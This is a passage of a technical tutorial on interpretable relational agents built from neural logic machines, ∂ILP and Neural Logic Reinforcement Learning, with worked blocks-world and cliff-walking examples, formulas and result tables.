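# Neural Logic Machines and Differentiable Forward Chaining for Interpretable Relational Agents

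## Predicates, forward chaining and inspectable policies

Neural logic machines and differentiable forward chainers are neural networks whose computation resembles logical deduction. Their input is a set of facts about objects, such as which block rests on which. Each layer combines facts into new facts, much as a person applies if-then rules, and the last layer outputs a conclusion or a choice of action. Like other neural networks, they have many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs are good. A reader can't tell from an ordinary network's weights how it decides. The logical designs are meant to let a person turn the weights into rules and check how an agent decides before relying on it.

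The work draws on inductive logic programming, which finds rules that fit examples, and on reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour through reward. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) rebuilt inductive logic programming as a trainable network called ∂ILP, and *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) adapted that network to agents.

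### A small blocks world

Put block a on block b, and stand b and c on the floor. The objects are a, b, c and the floor. A predicate is a property of an object, or a relation among objects, that is true or false. On(x, y), meaning that x rests directly on y, takes two arguments and so has arity 2. IsGround(x), true only of the floor, has arity 1. The letters x and y are variables, which stand for any object. Replacing them with particular objects gives a ground atom, and four ground atoms describe the whole scene:

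- On(a, b)
- On(b, floor)
- On(c, floor)
- IsGround(floor)

This list doesn't include a statement that c is not on a. Logic programs usually rely on the closed-world assumption, which Cropper and Dumančić (2020) explain in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* as treating an atom as false if no fact or rule proves it true. Thirteen of the sixteen possible On atoms are false here and don't need to be listed. The drawback is that a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. For example, the conclusion that c has nothing on top becomes false once somebody puts a fourth block on c.

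Rules derive further facts. The ones below follow the description of the blocks world that Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Logic Machines*, use as their running example:

- Clear(x) ← ∀y ¬On(y, x)
- Moveable(x) ← ¬IsGround(x) ∧ Clear(x)
- Placeable(x) ← Clear(x) ∨ IsGround(x)
- ValidMove(x, y) ← Moveable(x) ∧ Placeable(y)

The atom to the left of the arrow is the head, and it is true whenever the body, on the right, is true. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". The quantifier ∀ means "for all", and ∃ means "there exists". Under the top rule, an object is clear if, for every y, y is not on it. All four rules are lifted, meaning that they name no particular block, and they apply unchanged to a world of three blocks or three hundred.

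ValidMove is a Horn clause, a rule with at most one atom in its head and a body of non-negated atoms joined by "and". Clear is not a Horn clause, because it needs negation. Jiang and Luo's agent works in a language without negation. No rule in that language can define "x is on top of its column" from On alone, so they had to supply that predicate as an input.

### Forward chaining by hand

Forward chaining starts from known facts, applies the rules to derive new ones, and repeats. In the scene above it goes as follows.

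1. *Clear.* No fact places anything on a, so Clear(a) holds. On(a, b) is true, which rules out Clear(b). Nothing is on c, so Clear(c) holds. The floor carries two blocks and is not clear.
2. *Moveable.* Both a and c are clear and neither is the ground, which gives Moveable(a) and Moveable(c).
3. *Placeable.* Clear(a) and Clear(c) give Placeable(a) and Placeable(c), and IsGround(floor) gives Placeable(floor).
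4. *ValidMove.* Two moveable objects and three placeable ones make six pairs. Two of the pairs would set a block on itself, and Dong and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that different arguments be different objects. Four moves remain: a onto c, a to the floor, c onto a, and c to the floor.

Another pass over the rules adds nothing, so the process stops. Moving c to the floor counts as a valid move even though c is already there. The ValidMove rule allows this because none of its conditions compares the destination with the block's current position. Anyone who reads the rule can see this flaw and how to fix it.

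Evans and Grefenstette define forward chaining precisely for rules without negation. One step takes a set of rules R and a set of ground atoms X, and returns X plus the head of every ground instance of a rule in R whose body atoms are all in X. Repeating the step until the set stops growing gives everything that follows from the rules and the initial atoms. The procedure still works in the blocks example, where the rules negate only On and IsGround, because the initial facts fully determine both predicates.

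Some concepts take many rounds of inference to derive. Suppose Above(x, y) holds if On(x, y), or if there is a z such that On(x, z) and Above(z, y). The second clause is recursive. If a is on b, and b and c are on the floor, the first round yields Above(a, b), Above(b, floor) and Above(c, floor), and the second yields Above(a, floor). In a tower of ten blocks, it takes ten rounds to derive that the top block is above the floor. A network that performs one round per layer therefore needs enough layers for the longest chain of inference in its task.

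### Finding the rules

Here a person wrote the rules, but in inductive logic programming (ILP) a computer searches for them. Given background facts, positive examples and negative examples, it looks for rules that, together with the background facts, entail every positive example and no negative one.

Suppose the target predicate is Moveable, with Moveable(a) and Moveable(c) as positive examples and Moveable(b) and Moveable(floor) as negative ones. The candidate "x is moveable if x is on something" fails because it also covers b. "x is moveable if x is on something that is on something else" covers a but misses c. "x is moveable if x is clear" fits all four examples, even though it lacks the condition that x is not the floor. No further example from a real blocks world would reveal the omission, because some block always rests on the floor, so the floor is never clear. Several rules can fit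 the same examples, and a learner may return one that a person would not have written.

Trying candidates one by one soon becomes impossible. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, give a formula for the largest possible number of candidates. Let there be h predicates allowed in the head and p allowed in the body, none with an arity above k, and let a rule use at most v variables and m body atoms. There are then at most h·vᵏ possible heads and p·vᵏ possible body atoms, and the number of rules is at most

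h·vᵏ × [C(p·vᵏ, 1) + C(p·vᵏ, 2) + … + C(p·vᵏ, m)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With one head predicate, two body predicates, arity 2, three variables and two body atoms, this comes to 9 × (18 + 153) = 1,539 rules. A program is a set of rules, so there are about 1.2 million programs of at most two rules and about 608 million of at most three. Allowing four body predicates, four variables and three body atoms raises the count to 699,904 rules, and to roughly 245 billion programs of at most two rules. Many of these are duplicates with renamed variables, but the growth is real: in two of Cropper and Morel's own experiments the spaces held about 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ rules.

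The search grows again when the learner lacks useful intermediate concepts. If the background contained only On and IsGround, a learner might have to define its own equivalent of Clear, known as an invented predicate, before it could define Moveable. ILP systems keep the search manageable with a language bias, a restriction on the form of rules they consider. Choosing a good bias takes skill, because it must be tight enough for the search to finish without excluding the right rule.

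### Numbers in place of true and false

Evans and Grefenstette started from an established way to run the search, which is to generate all the candidate rules, attach a true/false flag to each, and have a solver look for a setting of the flags that fits the examples. Neural networks instead learn by gradient descent, which works out how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, a number that measures error, and then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A true/false flag can't change by a tiny amount, so the loss jumps when the flag flips and gradient descent has no slope to follow.

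Differentiable systems replace each flag with a weight and the truth of each ground atom with a valuation, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the network mixes two definitions of Moveable, "x is clear" with weight w and "x is on something" with weight 1 − w. For block b, which is not moveable, the first definition gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the valuation of Moveable(b) is 1 − w. At w = 0.5 the valuation is 0.5, but it should be 0. The usual loss for a false atom with valuation v is −log(1 − v), which here equals −log w. Its slope is −1/w, or −2 at w = 0.5, so gradient descent raises w and gives the better definition more weight. Block a does not affect w because both definitions give it a valuation of 1.

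The connectives need versions that work on such numbers. A common set, which Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, use, is this:

| Logic | Soft version | Result for a = 0.9, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a | 0.1 |
| A and B | ab | 0.45 |
| A or B | a + b − ab | 0.95 |
| there exists | maximum over objects | 0.9 |
| for all | minimum over objects | 0.5 |

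When every input is exactly 0 or 1, these formulas agree with ordinary logic. Other formulas do too, and the choice affects training. The minimum could also represent "and", but *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) points out that its slope is zero for every input except the smallest. Only that input receives a learning signal, whereas the product passes a signal to both. Evans and Grefenstette compared the product, the minimum and max(0, a + b − 1) on 20 small ILP problems, and the product consistently did best.

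The product has its own weakness, because its value and slopes shrink when a rule has many uncertain conditions. Twenty conditions at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.12. The quantifiers still use maximum and minimum, so "there exists" sends a training signal only to the object with the highest value. Van Krieken and colleagues consider that reasonable, but they are more critical of using the minimum for "for all", where a single genuine exception can absorb the whole correction. The product also breaks some laws of logic at intermediate values. "A and A" should equal A, but at a = 0.5 the product gives 0.25, so logically equivalent rules can produce different numbers until training has pushed the valuations close to 0 or 1.

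### Agents that act on relations

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards rather than from correct answers. It observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward, such as 1 when it completes a tower and 0 before that. Its policy, π(action | state), gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to maximise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's weights along the average of A × ∇log π(action | state), where the advantage A is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. This makes better-than-average actions more probable and worse ones less probable. Estimates of A from a handful of trials are noisy, so many methods train a second function, the critic, to predict future reward. Zimmer and colleagues note that a critic makes the updates less noisy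 but introduces some bias.

Relational reinforcement learning describes states and actions by objects and their relations. A conventional agent for the blocks world might instead take in a fixed-length list of numbers that encodes the positions of three blocks, which leaves no room for a fourth. Jiang and Luo trace the relational approach to Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, who combined reinforcement learning with ILP in 2001. Their agent had to plan in a blocks world without knowing in advance what its actions would do, and it learned a relational description of the reward to expect from each action. This relational form let the agent abstract from its specific goal and reuse earlier learning in more complex situations.

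A relational policy can be as short as one rule. This rule is enough to unstack any set of towers: move x to the floor if x is clear and x is on something other than the floor. In the example scene, it selects only a.

Jiang and Luo criticize the early systems for scaling poorly and for using operations without gradients, which kept them from using advances in deep reinforcement learning. Most also depended on people to supply helpful predicates, such as a count of the blocks. Soft logic can provide the missing gradients. The valuation of an atom like Move(a, floor) can set the probability of that action, so reward can train the rules used to derive the atom.

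### What "interpretable" can mean

Jiang and Luo use Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability, the ability to explain or present a decision in understandable terms. For a logical agent, this can mean that someone can print its rules, that the agent executes the rules as printed, or that a person can follow them. A system may meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Some designs learn policies that cannot be printed in a readable form. A neural logic machine's inputs and outputs are named predicates, but ordinary neural networks combine them inside each layer, and Zimmer and colleagues conclude that the machine cannot provide an interpretable solution after training.

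The rules ∂ILP prints can differ from the program it runs. To extract a program, Evans and Grefenstette keep every clause whose probability exceeds 0.1, a threshold they call arbitrary. If three candidate clauses ended with weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the printout would list the first two as equals and omit the third, while the network would still mix all three. The two match when one weight approaches 1, and on error-free problems training reached such solutions unless it got stuck. Training on reward pushes weights towards 1 less strongly, because an agent chooses well as long as the best action has the highest valuation, and that may be possible with weight spread across several clauses. To address this, Jiang and Luo changed how valuations become action probabilities so that the agent gained by moving its rule weights towards 1.

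Even a program that states an agent's policy exactly may be hard to read. Evans and Grefenstette concede that this is true of large programs with many invented predicates, though they still expect such programs to be easier to read than a large array of numbers. An invented predicate has a label such as "pred1", and the reader has to work out that it means "clear". Cropper and Dumančić describe a stricter standard, Donald Michie's notion of ultra-strong machine learning, which requires that the learned rules measurably improve the performance of a person who receives them. A forty-rule program could fail this test even if it reproduced an agent's every move.

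## Weighting candidate rules: ∂ILP and Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning

Evans and Grefenstette's ∂ILP generates candidate rules that a person can read before training begins, and gradient descent then adjusts only the weights on those rules. Jiang and Luo's Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning (NLRL) uses the same idea to choose actions. The drawback is that a person has to limit the candidates in advance, and the computer has to evaluate all of them at every step.

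### Generating the candidates

A person first writes rule templates and a program template. A rule template specifies how many variables a rule's body may contain that are not in its head, and whether the body may use predicates that the system defines. The program template lists the invented predicates and their arities, assigns two rule templates to each predicate that needs a definition, and sets the number of rounds of forward chaining. Every candidate clause has exactly two atoms in its body, contains no constants and uses predicates of arity 2 or less. The two-atom limit is not very restrictive, because an invented predicate can stand for part of a longer body.

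One of Evans and Grefenstette's examples shows how many candidates this produces. In blocks-world terms, the task is to define Above from three facts about a tower: On(a, b), On(b, c) and On(c, d). The six true Above atoms are positive examples and the other ten are negative. One rule template allows no extra variables and only On in the body. The other allows one extra variable and requires Above in the body, which makes recursion possible. The system discards clauses whose head has a variable missing from the body, clauses that repeat the head in the body, and duplicates that differ only in the order of the atoms. Eight candidates remain for the first template and 58 for the second. The correct definition takes one from each:

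- Above(x, y) ← On(x, y) ∧ On(x, y)
- Above(x, y) ← On(x, z) ∧ Above(z, y)

The repeated atom in the first clause only fills the second place in the body.

### Soft deduction

Because two clauses define each predicate, ∂ILP puts its weights on pairs of clauses. The example has 8 × 58 = 464 pairs. The softmax function turns the raw weights W into probabilities by giving pair i the probability exp(Wᵢ) / Σ exp(W), where the sum runs over all the pairs. The probabilities add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Three pairs with raw weights of 2, 0 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If training raises the first weight from 2 to 6, the first probability rises to about 0.995.

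The system stores its conclusions as a list of valuations, one for each ground atom. The given facts start at 1 and all other atoms at 0. Each round of deduction has four steps.

1. *Apply each clause.* For r(x, y) ← p(x, z) ∧ q(z, y), the system tries every object as z, multiplies the valuations of the two body atoms and keeps the largest product. Suppose that p(a, a) = 1, p(a, b) = 0.9, q(a, b) = 0 and q(b, b) = 0.8. Then z = a gives 0 and z = b gives 0.72, so the clause gives r(a, b) the value 0.72.
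2. *Combine each pair.* For every atom, the system takes the larger of the two clauses' values.
3. *Average over the pairs.* Each pair's values count in proportion to its probability.
4. *Merge with the old valuations.* If an atom had valuation x and this round derives y, its new valuation is x + y − xy.

The last step can count the same evidence twice. If the clause above has all the weight, r(a, b) is 0.72 after one round and 0.92 after two, even though there are no new facts. Taking the larger of x and y would avoid this, but Evans and Grefenstette found that it obstructed the gradients. On a task about even and odd numbers, the change cut the share of successful runs from 100% to 34%.

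After the final round, the loss compares the valuations of the target atoms with their correct labels. Every step from the weights to the loss is differentiable. The system generates clauses and matches them to ground atoms before training starts, so those steps don't need gradients.

### What ∂ILP learned

Evans and Grefenstette tested the system on 20 small problems about numbers, lists, family trees and graphs. They ran each problem 200 times from different random weights and counted a run as successful if its mean squared error on new data was below 0.0001. The system solved every problem in at least some runs, and it solved 11 of the 20 in every run. Metagol, an established ILP system without neural components, failed on three of the 20 because it fell into infinite loops.

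The hardest problems needed several invented predicates. "Fizz", the task of recognising multiples of 3, succeeded in only 10% of runs. "Buzz", which does the same for 5, succeeded in 14%, and it was the one task where using the minimum for "and" beat the product, with 35%. A successful Fizz run learned this program, in which Succ(x, y) means that y is x + 1:

- Fizz(x) ← Zero(x)
- Fizz(x) ← Fizz(y) ∧ pred1(y, x)
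- pred1(x, y) ← Succ(x, z) ∧ pred2(z, y)
- pred2(x, y) ← Succ(x, z) ∧ Succ(z, y)

Here pred2 means "y is two more than x" and pred1 means "y is three more than x". The training data covered only the numbers 0 to 6, but the program is correct for any natural number. Evans and Grefenstette argue that a low success rate is tolerable, because a user can train 100 times and keep the run with the lowest training loss. All the candidates are general rules, so a program that fits the training data has a good chance of working on other data. The user does need enough compute for all 100 runs.

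∂ILP also tolerates wrong labels, whereas a conventional ILP system fails on them because it requires rules that fit every example. Evans and Grefenstette tested this on six tasks by mislabelling a fixed proportion of the examples throughout training. With 10% of labels wrong, the mean squared error was zero to three decimal places on four tasks, and 0.005 and 0.065 on the other two. With 20% wrong, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171. A few wrong labels don't change which rule is learned, because a rule that fits most of the examples still has a lower loss than the alternatives.

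In another experiment, Evans and Grefenstette connected ∂ILP to an image classifier, which supplied probabilities for the digits in two pictures. The task was to judge whether the left digit was smaller than the right. ∂ILP still learned the relation when they withheld 70% of the possible number pairs from training, while a standard neural network did worse as they withheld more. Different runs of ∂ILP found different programs. One defined "less than" directly, while another, which they considered harder to read, counted up from the left number and checked whether it reached the right one.

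### The memory problem

Let K be the total number of clause pairs, T the number of rounds, C the number of objects, P the number of predicates and n the number of ground atoms, which is at most P·C² + 1. According to Evans and Grefenstette's analysis, the main parts of the computation must store

2·n·T·K + 3·n·C·K

numbers. The Above example has two predicates, four blocks, three rounds and 464 pairs, so it needs about 276,000 numbers, or roughly one megabyte. With 40 blocks it would need about 187 million, or 750 megabytes. Ten times as many objects take almost 700 times as much memory, because the second term grows with the cube of C. If both templates had 58 candidates, the number of pairs would rise to 3,364 and the total would exceed five gigabytes, all to learn a single predicate.

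This is why ∂ILP has no predicates of arity 3 and was tested only on small data sets. The ∂ILP paper lists a chess problem and a robot-waiter problem that Metagol can solve but ∂ILP cannot. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) still describes generating candidates as memory-intensive, and presents a rule learner that omits this step.

Weighting each clause separately would require far fewer weights, 8 + 58 = 66 in the example instead of 464. Evans and Grefenstette first tried this design but abandoned it because it got stuck on the harder tasks. When two clauses defined the same predicate, the early model kept only the larger result for each atom and lost the information in the other.

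The need for templates is another limitation, which Evans and Grefenstette call the key weakness of existing ILP systems, including their own. They tried to do without hand-written templates by having a large cluster of machines work through the possible ones, starting with the simplest, but this took a massive amount of computation.

### From rules to actions

Jiang and Luo's NLRL has three parts. A state encoder turns the agent's situation into ground atoms and adds background facts. A deduction network derives new atoms, including some that name actions. An action decoder converts the valuations of those atoms into action probabilities. Jiang and Luo wrote the encoder and decoder by hand, but they note that neural networks could do both jobs.

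The deduction network returns to weights on single clauses. One round computes

eₜ₊₁ = e₀ + ⊕ₙ Σⱼ wₙⱼ hₙⱼ(eₜ).

Here eₜ is the list of valuations after t rounds, and e₀ holds the initial facts. The index n runs over the rule templates and j over the candidate clauses of each template. Clause j of template n has weight wₙⱼ, and hₙⱼ(eₜ) is the result of applying it to the current valuations. A softmax makes the weights within each template add up to 1. The symbol ⊕ is the soft "or", a + b − ab, which combines the results of different templates.

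When two clauses define one predicate, this formula keeps a contribution from both, whereas the design that Evans and Grefenstette abandoned kept only the larger. Each round also adds its conclusions to the initial facts instead of to the previous round's conclusions, so an atom's valuation doesn't creep upwards as it can in ∂ILP. Jiang and Luo's models used less than ten gigabytes of memory in all their experiments.

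### The action decoder in numbers

Let l(a) be the valuation of action a, σ the sum of all the action valuations and |A| the number of actions. The probability of choosing a is

- l(a) / σ, if σ is at least 1;
- l(a) + (1 − σ) / |A|, if σ is less than 1.

In the second case, the decoder divides the missing probability evenly among all the actions. If a state has 25 possible actions, only one of which is right, and every wrong action has valuation 0, the probability of the right action depends on its valuation as follows.

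| Valuation of the right action | Probability under plain normalisation | Probability under NLRL's decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.904 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

Plain normalisation always divides by σ, so the agent gains nothing by increasing the weight of the right rule. Jiang and Luo found that this led to "tricky policies", which relied on small differences between valuations and had no clearly dominant rules. With their decoder, an agent whose rule has a weight of 0.2 acts at random most of the time, and it earns more reward as the weight rises.

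The incentive disappears once σ reaches 1. If three actions are equally good and each has a valuation of 0.4, the decoder gives each a probability of one third, the same as if all three valuations were 1. A task that usually has several good moves therefore puts less pressure on the weights.

### Stack, Unstack and On

Jiang and Luo tested the agent on three tasks with four blocks and a floor. In Stack, it has to gather scattered blocks into one column. In Unstack, it has to spread a column out on the floor. In On, it has to put block a directly on block b, starting with a at the bottom of a column of four. The encoder supplies On(x, y), Top(x) and IsFloor(x), and the On task also has the background fact GoalOn(a, b). The 25 action atoms have the form Move(x, y), one for each ordered pair of the five objects. Impossible moves have no effect. The agent receives a reward of −0.02 for every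 move and 1 for reaching the goal, and an episode ends after 50 moves.

Every task used the same templates for invented predicates, while the templates for action predicates varied. Jiang and Luo say an exhaustive search can easily find good action templates. For comparison, they trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard neural network, which took the position of each block as input. They tested both agents, without further training, on rearranged blocks and on scenes with five, six and seven blocks. The table shows the average return (total reward per episode) over 500 episodes.

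| Task | NLRL | MLP | Random moves | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack, four blocks (training) | 0.937 | 0.940 | −0.807 | 0.940 |
| Unstack, seven blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Stack, four blocks (training) | 0.910 | 0.940 | −0.292 | 0.940 |
| Stack, seven blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | −0.973 | 0.880 |
| On, four blocks (training) | 0.915 | 0.920 | −0.837 | 0.920 |
| On, seven blocks | 0.844 | −0.980 | −0.980 | 0.860 |

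On seven-block Unstack, NLRL fell 0.012 short of the optimum, or a little over half a wasted move per episode. The MLP scored perfectly in training but failed on all the larger scenes. It also failed when Jiang and Luo just swapped the top two blocks in Unstack, scoring −0.940.

This comparison somewhat favours NLRL. Each agent trained from a single starting arrangement, which an MLP can solve by memorising one sequence of moves. The extra blocks also used MLP inputs that had always been zero in training. A fairer comparison would have used an MLP trained from many arrangements.

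A later experiment rules out the form of input as an explanation for the MLP's poor generalization. In *Off-Policy Differentiable Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) gave logical agents and MLPs the same observations and trained the MLPs with two stronger learning algorithms. When they changed the order of the blocks in On, the MLPs dropped from above 0.93 to −0.985 and −0.821, while NLRL stayed at 0.88. Those agents still trained from one arrangement, so the experiment doesn't show how an MLP would do with more varied training. On the original task, NLRL scored 0.881 against a best result of 0.940, a wider gap than in Jiang and Luo's figures. Jiang and Luo reported only their first training run because, they said, the results were stable across random seeds.

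### Reading the Stack policy

These are the clauses that make up the learned Stack policy, with their weights:

- 0.964: pred1(x, y) ← On(x, z) ∧ Top(y)
- 0.970: pred2(x) ← On(x, y) ∧ IsFloor(y)
- 0.960: pred3(x) ← On(x, y) ∧ pred1(y, x)
- 0.923: pred4(x, y) ← pred2(x) ∧ pred1(y, x)
- 0.903: Move(x, y) ← pred3(y) ∧ pred4(x, y)

A reader has to interpret the predicates by starting from the known ones. Only blocks rest on things, so pred1(x, y) means that x is a block and y is the top of a column. Jiang and Luo found no useful concept in pred1. The predicate pred2(x) means that x is on the floor.

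The predicate pred3(x) holds when x is on some y, y is itself a block, and x is on top, so x is the top of a column at least two blocks high. The predicate pred4(x, y) holds when x is on the floor with nothing on it and y is any block. The last clause then means taking a single block from the floor and putting it on a column of at least two blocks.

The second argument of pred4 is unnecessary. "x is on the floor and x is on top" would be enough, but the system discarded that clause before training because y appears in its head but not in its body. Jiang and Luo attribute the clumsy wording to this pruning rule.

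Reading the clauses also exposes a flaw, which Jiang and Luo point out. If all the blocks are on the floor, as they were at the start of every training episode, there is no column of two, so pred3 is false everywhere and no Move atom follows. The agent then moves at random. The same happens when there are no single blocks on the floor, for example in a scene with two columns of two.

We can use the weights to estimate how much the flaw lowers the return. With all blocks on the floor, the 25 actions are equally likely and 12 of them put one block on another, so the agent needs about 2.1 attempts to start a column. Two single blocks remain, and the agent adds the first in about one move. For the last block, multiplying the weights along the chain of clauses gives the right move a valuation of only 0.72, although no individual weight is below 0.90. The decoder raises this to a probability of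 0.73, which means about 1.4 attempts. The total is roughly 4.5 moves when three would be enough, which gives an estimated return of 0.91, compared with the 0.910 that Jiang and Luo measured.

The estimate is less accurate for seven blocks, where the same reasoning gives 0.86 but the measured return was 0.828. The standard deviation was 0.179, far more than a few wasted moves can explain, so some episodes probably went badly wrong. The printed clauses omit all low-weight candidates, which still have some influence on the agent.

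Repairing the policy is harder than finding its flaw. A new clause could let the agent put one single block on another, but it would also apply when a column already stood beside two single blocks, and the agent might start a second column. Restricting the clause to scenes without a column requires negation, which NLRL's language lacks.

The On policy has a similar gap. One of its rules moves the top block of any column to the floor, and the other moves x onto y whenever x is on top and GoalOn(x, y) holds. Jiang and Luo note that the agent unstacks everything even when it doesn't need to, and does less well if b starts below a. The second rule doesn't check whether b is clear, so once a is free the agent wastes moves trying to put it on a covered block.

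### Cliff-walking

The remaining task uses a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The squares between these corners are a cliff, and stepping onto them ends the episode with a reward of −1. The encoder gives the agent's column x and row y as Current(x, y), together with basic facts about the numbers 0 to 4. The table describes the agent's learned clauses in words.

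| Conclusion | Condition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Up | The agent's row is number 0 | 0.982 |
| Right | Some number comes just before the agent's row number | 0.990 |
| Left | The agent's column number is its own successor | 0.653 |
| Down | The agent's column is the last one | 0.411 |
| Down | pred(x) holds and x is the last column | 0.561 |
| pred(x) | The agent is in column x, and some number is zero | 0.988 |

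The agent goes up from the bottom row, right from any higher row, and down in the last column. The clause for Left can never apply, because no number is its own successor. A reader can therefore tell that the agent never chooses to go left on the grid, which would be hard to establish by watching it.

The two clauses for Down split the weight but are equivalent. Some number is always zero, so pred(x) holds exactly when the agent is in column x. Splitting the weight does not reduce the reward, and nothing in training favored the shorter version.

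In the last column, the conditions for Right and Down are both true with nearly equal valuations. The agent therefore bumps into the wall about half the time, and each step down takes two moves on average. Counting moves this way gives a predicted return for each test.

| Start or grid | Predicted from the clauses | Measured | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left (training) | 0.86 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
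| Top left | 0.76 | 0.749 | 0.840 |
| Top right | 0.84 | 0.809 | 0.920 |
| Centre | 0.88 | 0.859 | 0.920 |
| 6 by 6 grid | 0.84 | 0.841 | 0.860 |
| 7 by 7 grid | 0.82 | 0.824 | 0.840 |

The predictions are close and correctly identify the top two corners and the centre as the starts where the agent loses most. The flaw wastes only one move in training, so removing it would have added little reward. The MLP scored 0.877 in training but below −0.9 in every other version.

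Jiang and Luo also tried a windy version, in which the agent has a 10% chance of moving down, whichever action it chooses. Here the MLP did better from all three new starting positions.

| Windy cliff-walking | NLRL | MLP | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left (training) | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Top left | 0.726 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| Top right | 0.834 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| Centre | 0.672 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
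| 6 by 6 grid | 0.345 | −1.110 | 0.748 |
| 7 by 7 grid | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

With wind, the MLP was almost optimal from the three positions where it had failed without wind, probably because the wind exposed it to more of the grid during training. If so, narrow training explains much of its failure in the calm version. It still couldn't handle a larger grid, because the new coordinates were not in its training data, whereas the rule "go right if you are above the bottom row" applies to a grid of any size. NLRL's rules were general but not especially good, since it remained well short of the optimum in every windy test.

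### Faster agents and better training

Most candidate rules turn out to be useless. After training an agent on the On task, Zhang and colleagues found that 1,981 of its 1,989 clauses had weights below 0.01. A reader therefore has only eight clauses to consider, but the computer still evaluates all 1,989 before each action. They estimate that a medium-sized problem requires about 20 million operations per decision, a hundred times as many as an MLP needs.

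Zhang and colleagues addressed this by skipping clauses with very small weights while the agent acts. They could drop 90% of the candidates without harming its performance. However, early in training, the policy that uses the shortened list differs slightly from the one that uses the full list, and NLRL's learning method assumes that the agent's experience comes from the same policy it is improving. When they added the shortcut to NLRL without changing the learning method, its return on a car-avoidance task fell from 0.947 to 0.488. They therefore used an off-policy method, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose, and the return with the shortcut was 0.960.

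The faster agent could play a bumper-car game from the *Rabbids* series in real time. It won all 21 matches against people, while an MLP agent with the same inputs won four of 20. The agent used its rules only to choose broad aims, such as moving to the centre or avoiding an opponent. Separately trained sub-policies steered the car, and a pretrained network computed some of the facts that the rules used, so the rules explain only part of what the car did.

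Later systems handle the long list of clauses in different ways. Differentiable Logic Machines, by Zimmer and colleagues, also solve Stack, Unstack and On, but put weights on predicates instead of whole rules. Some agents for Atari games keep the weighted rules but use a trained neural network to guide the search for candidates.

Training is also harder than for an ordinary network. Li, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Logic Policy for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that learning a policy of this kind is a constrained optimisation problem in which the agent must maximise reward while staying within the set of policies that weighted rules can express. Suppose blocks c and d both stand alone on the floor beside a column topped by b. Lifted rules can't distinguish c from d, so Move(c, b) and Move(d, b) must have the same probability. After a few lucky trials with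 c, the target probabilities of an ordinary update might be 0.8 and 0.2, which no setting of the rule weights can produce.

Li and colleagues use mirror descent, a method designed for such constraints. Zhang and colleagues had earlier described their own training the same way. An MLP first estimates how much reward each action will bring. These estimates define an improved policy, the target, which ignores the rules. Training then moves the logical policy towards the policy closest to the target that the rules can express. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), where p is the logical policy and q is the target. The divergence is zero only when the two policies agree. In the example, the closest policy the rules permit gives each block a probability of 0.5.

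Li and colleagues derived a bound on the method's regret, the total reward an agent loses during learning relative to the best policy. They also compared mirror descent with three mainstream training methods, and the results supported their analysis. Better optimisation helps the agent find good weights for the clauses it has, but it can't add a clause the templates excluded.

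## How a neural logic machine performs forward chaining

A neural logic machine (NLM), designed by Dong and colleagues, works without a list of candidate rules. A person chooses the number of layers, the largest arity and the number of predicates each layer computes. Small neural networks inside the layers replace the written clauses of ∂ILP and NLRL. Nobody has to write templates, and the network can express negation and "for all", which NLRL's language lacks. The drawback is that training produces no clauses to print.

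### Predicates as tables

The network stores every predicate as a tensor, a table of numbers that can have any number of axes. For m objects, a property such as IsGround is a list of m numbers, a relation such as On is an m-by-m matrix, and a predicate of arity 3 is a cube. A predicate of arity 0, such as whether any block is clear, is a single number that describes the whole scene.

These tables describe the scene in which a stands on b, and b and c stand on the floor. Each row describes one object x.

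| x | On(x, a) | On(x, b) | On(x, c) | On(x, floor) | IsGround(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

The diagonal is empty because different arguments must be different objects. A predicate of arity r therefore has m × (m − 1) × … × (m − r + 1) entries, or 12 for On. If a task depends on how an object relates to itself, a separate property p′(x) = p(x, x) can hold those values. The published code keeps the full square and fills the diagonal with numbers that can't affect the result, 0 before taking a maximum and 1 before taking a minimum.

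Each entry is a valuation, which Dong and colleagues interpret as the probability that its ground atom is true. Input facts normally have a value of exactly 0 or 1, and later layers produce values in between.

### Inside a layer

An NLM of depth D and breadth B has D layers and handles predicates of arity up to B. Each layer contains B + 1 computation units, one for every arity from 0 to B. A unit combines only predicates of its own arity, so it first converts those of neighbouring arities to its own. Each unit works in four steps.

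1. *Expansion* adds an argument that has no effect. The property Moveable(x) becomes a relation between x and y that has the same value for every y.
2. *Reduction* removes the last argument. It replaces each row of On with its maximum, meaning "x is on something", and with its minimum, meaning "x is on everything". One relation therefore gives two properties.
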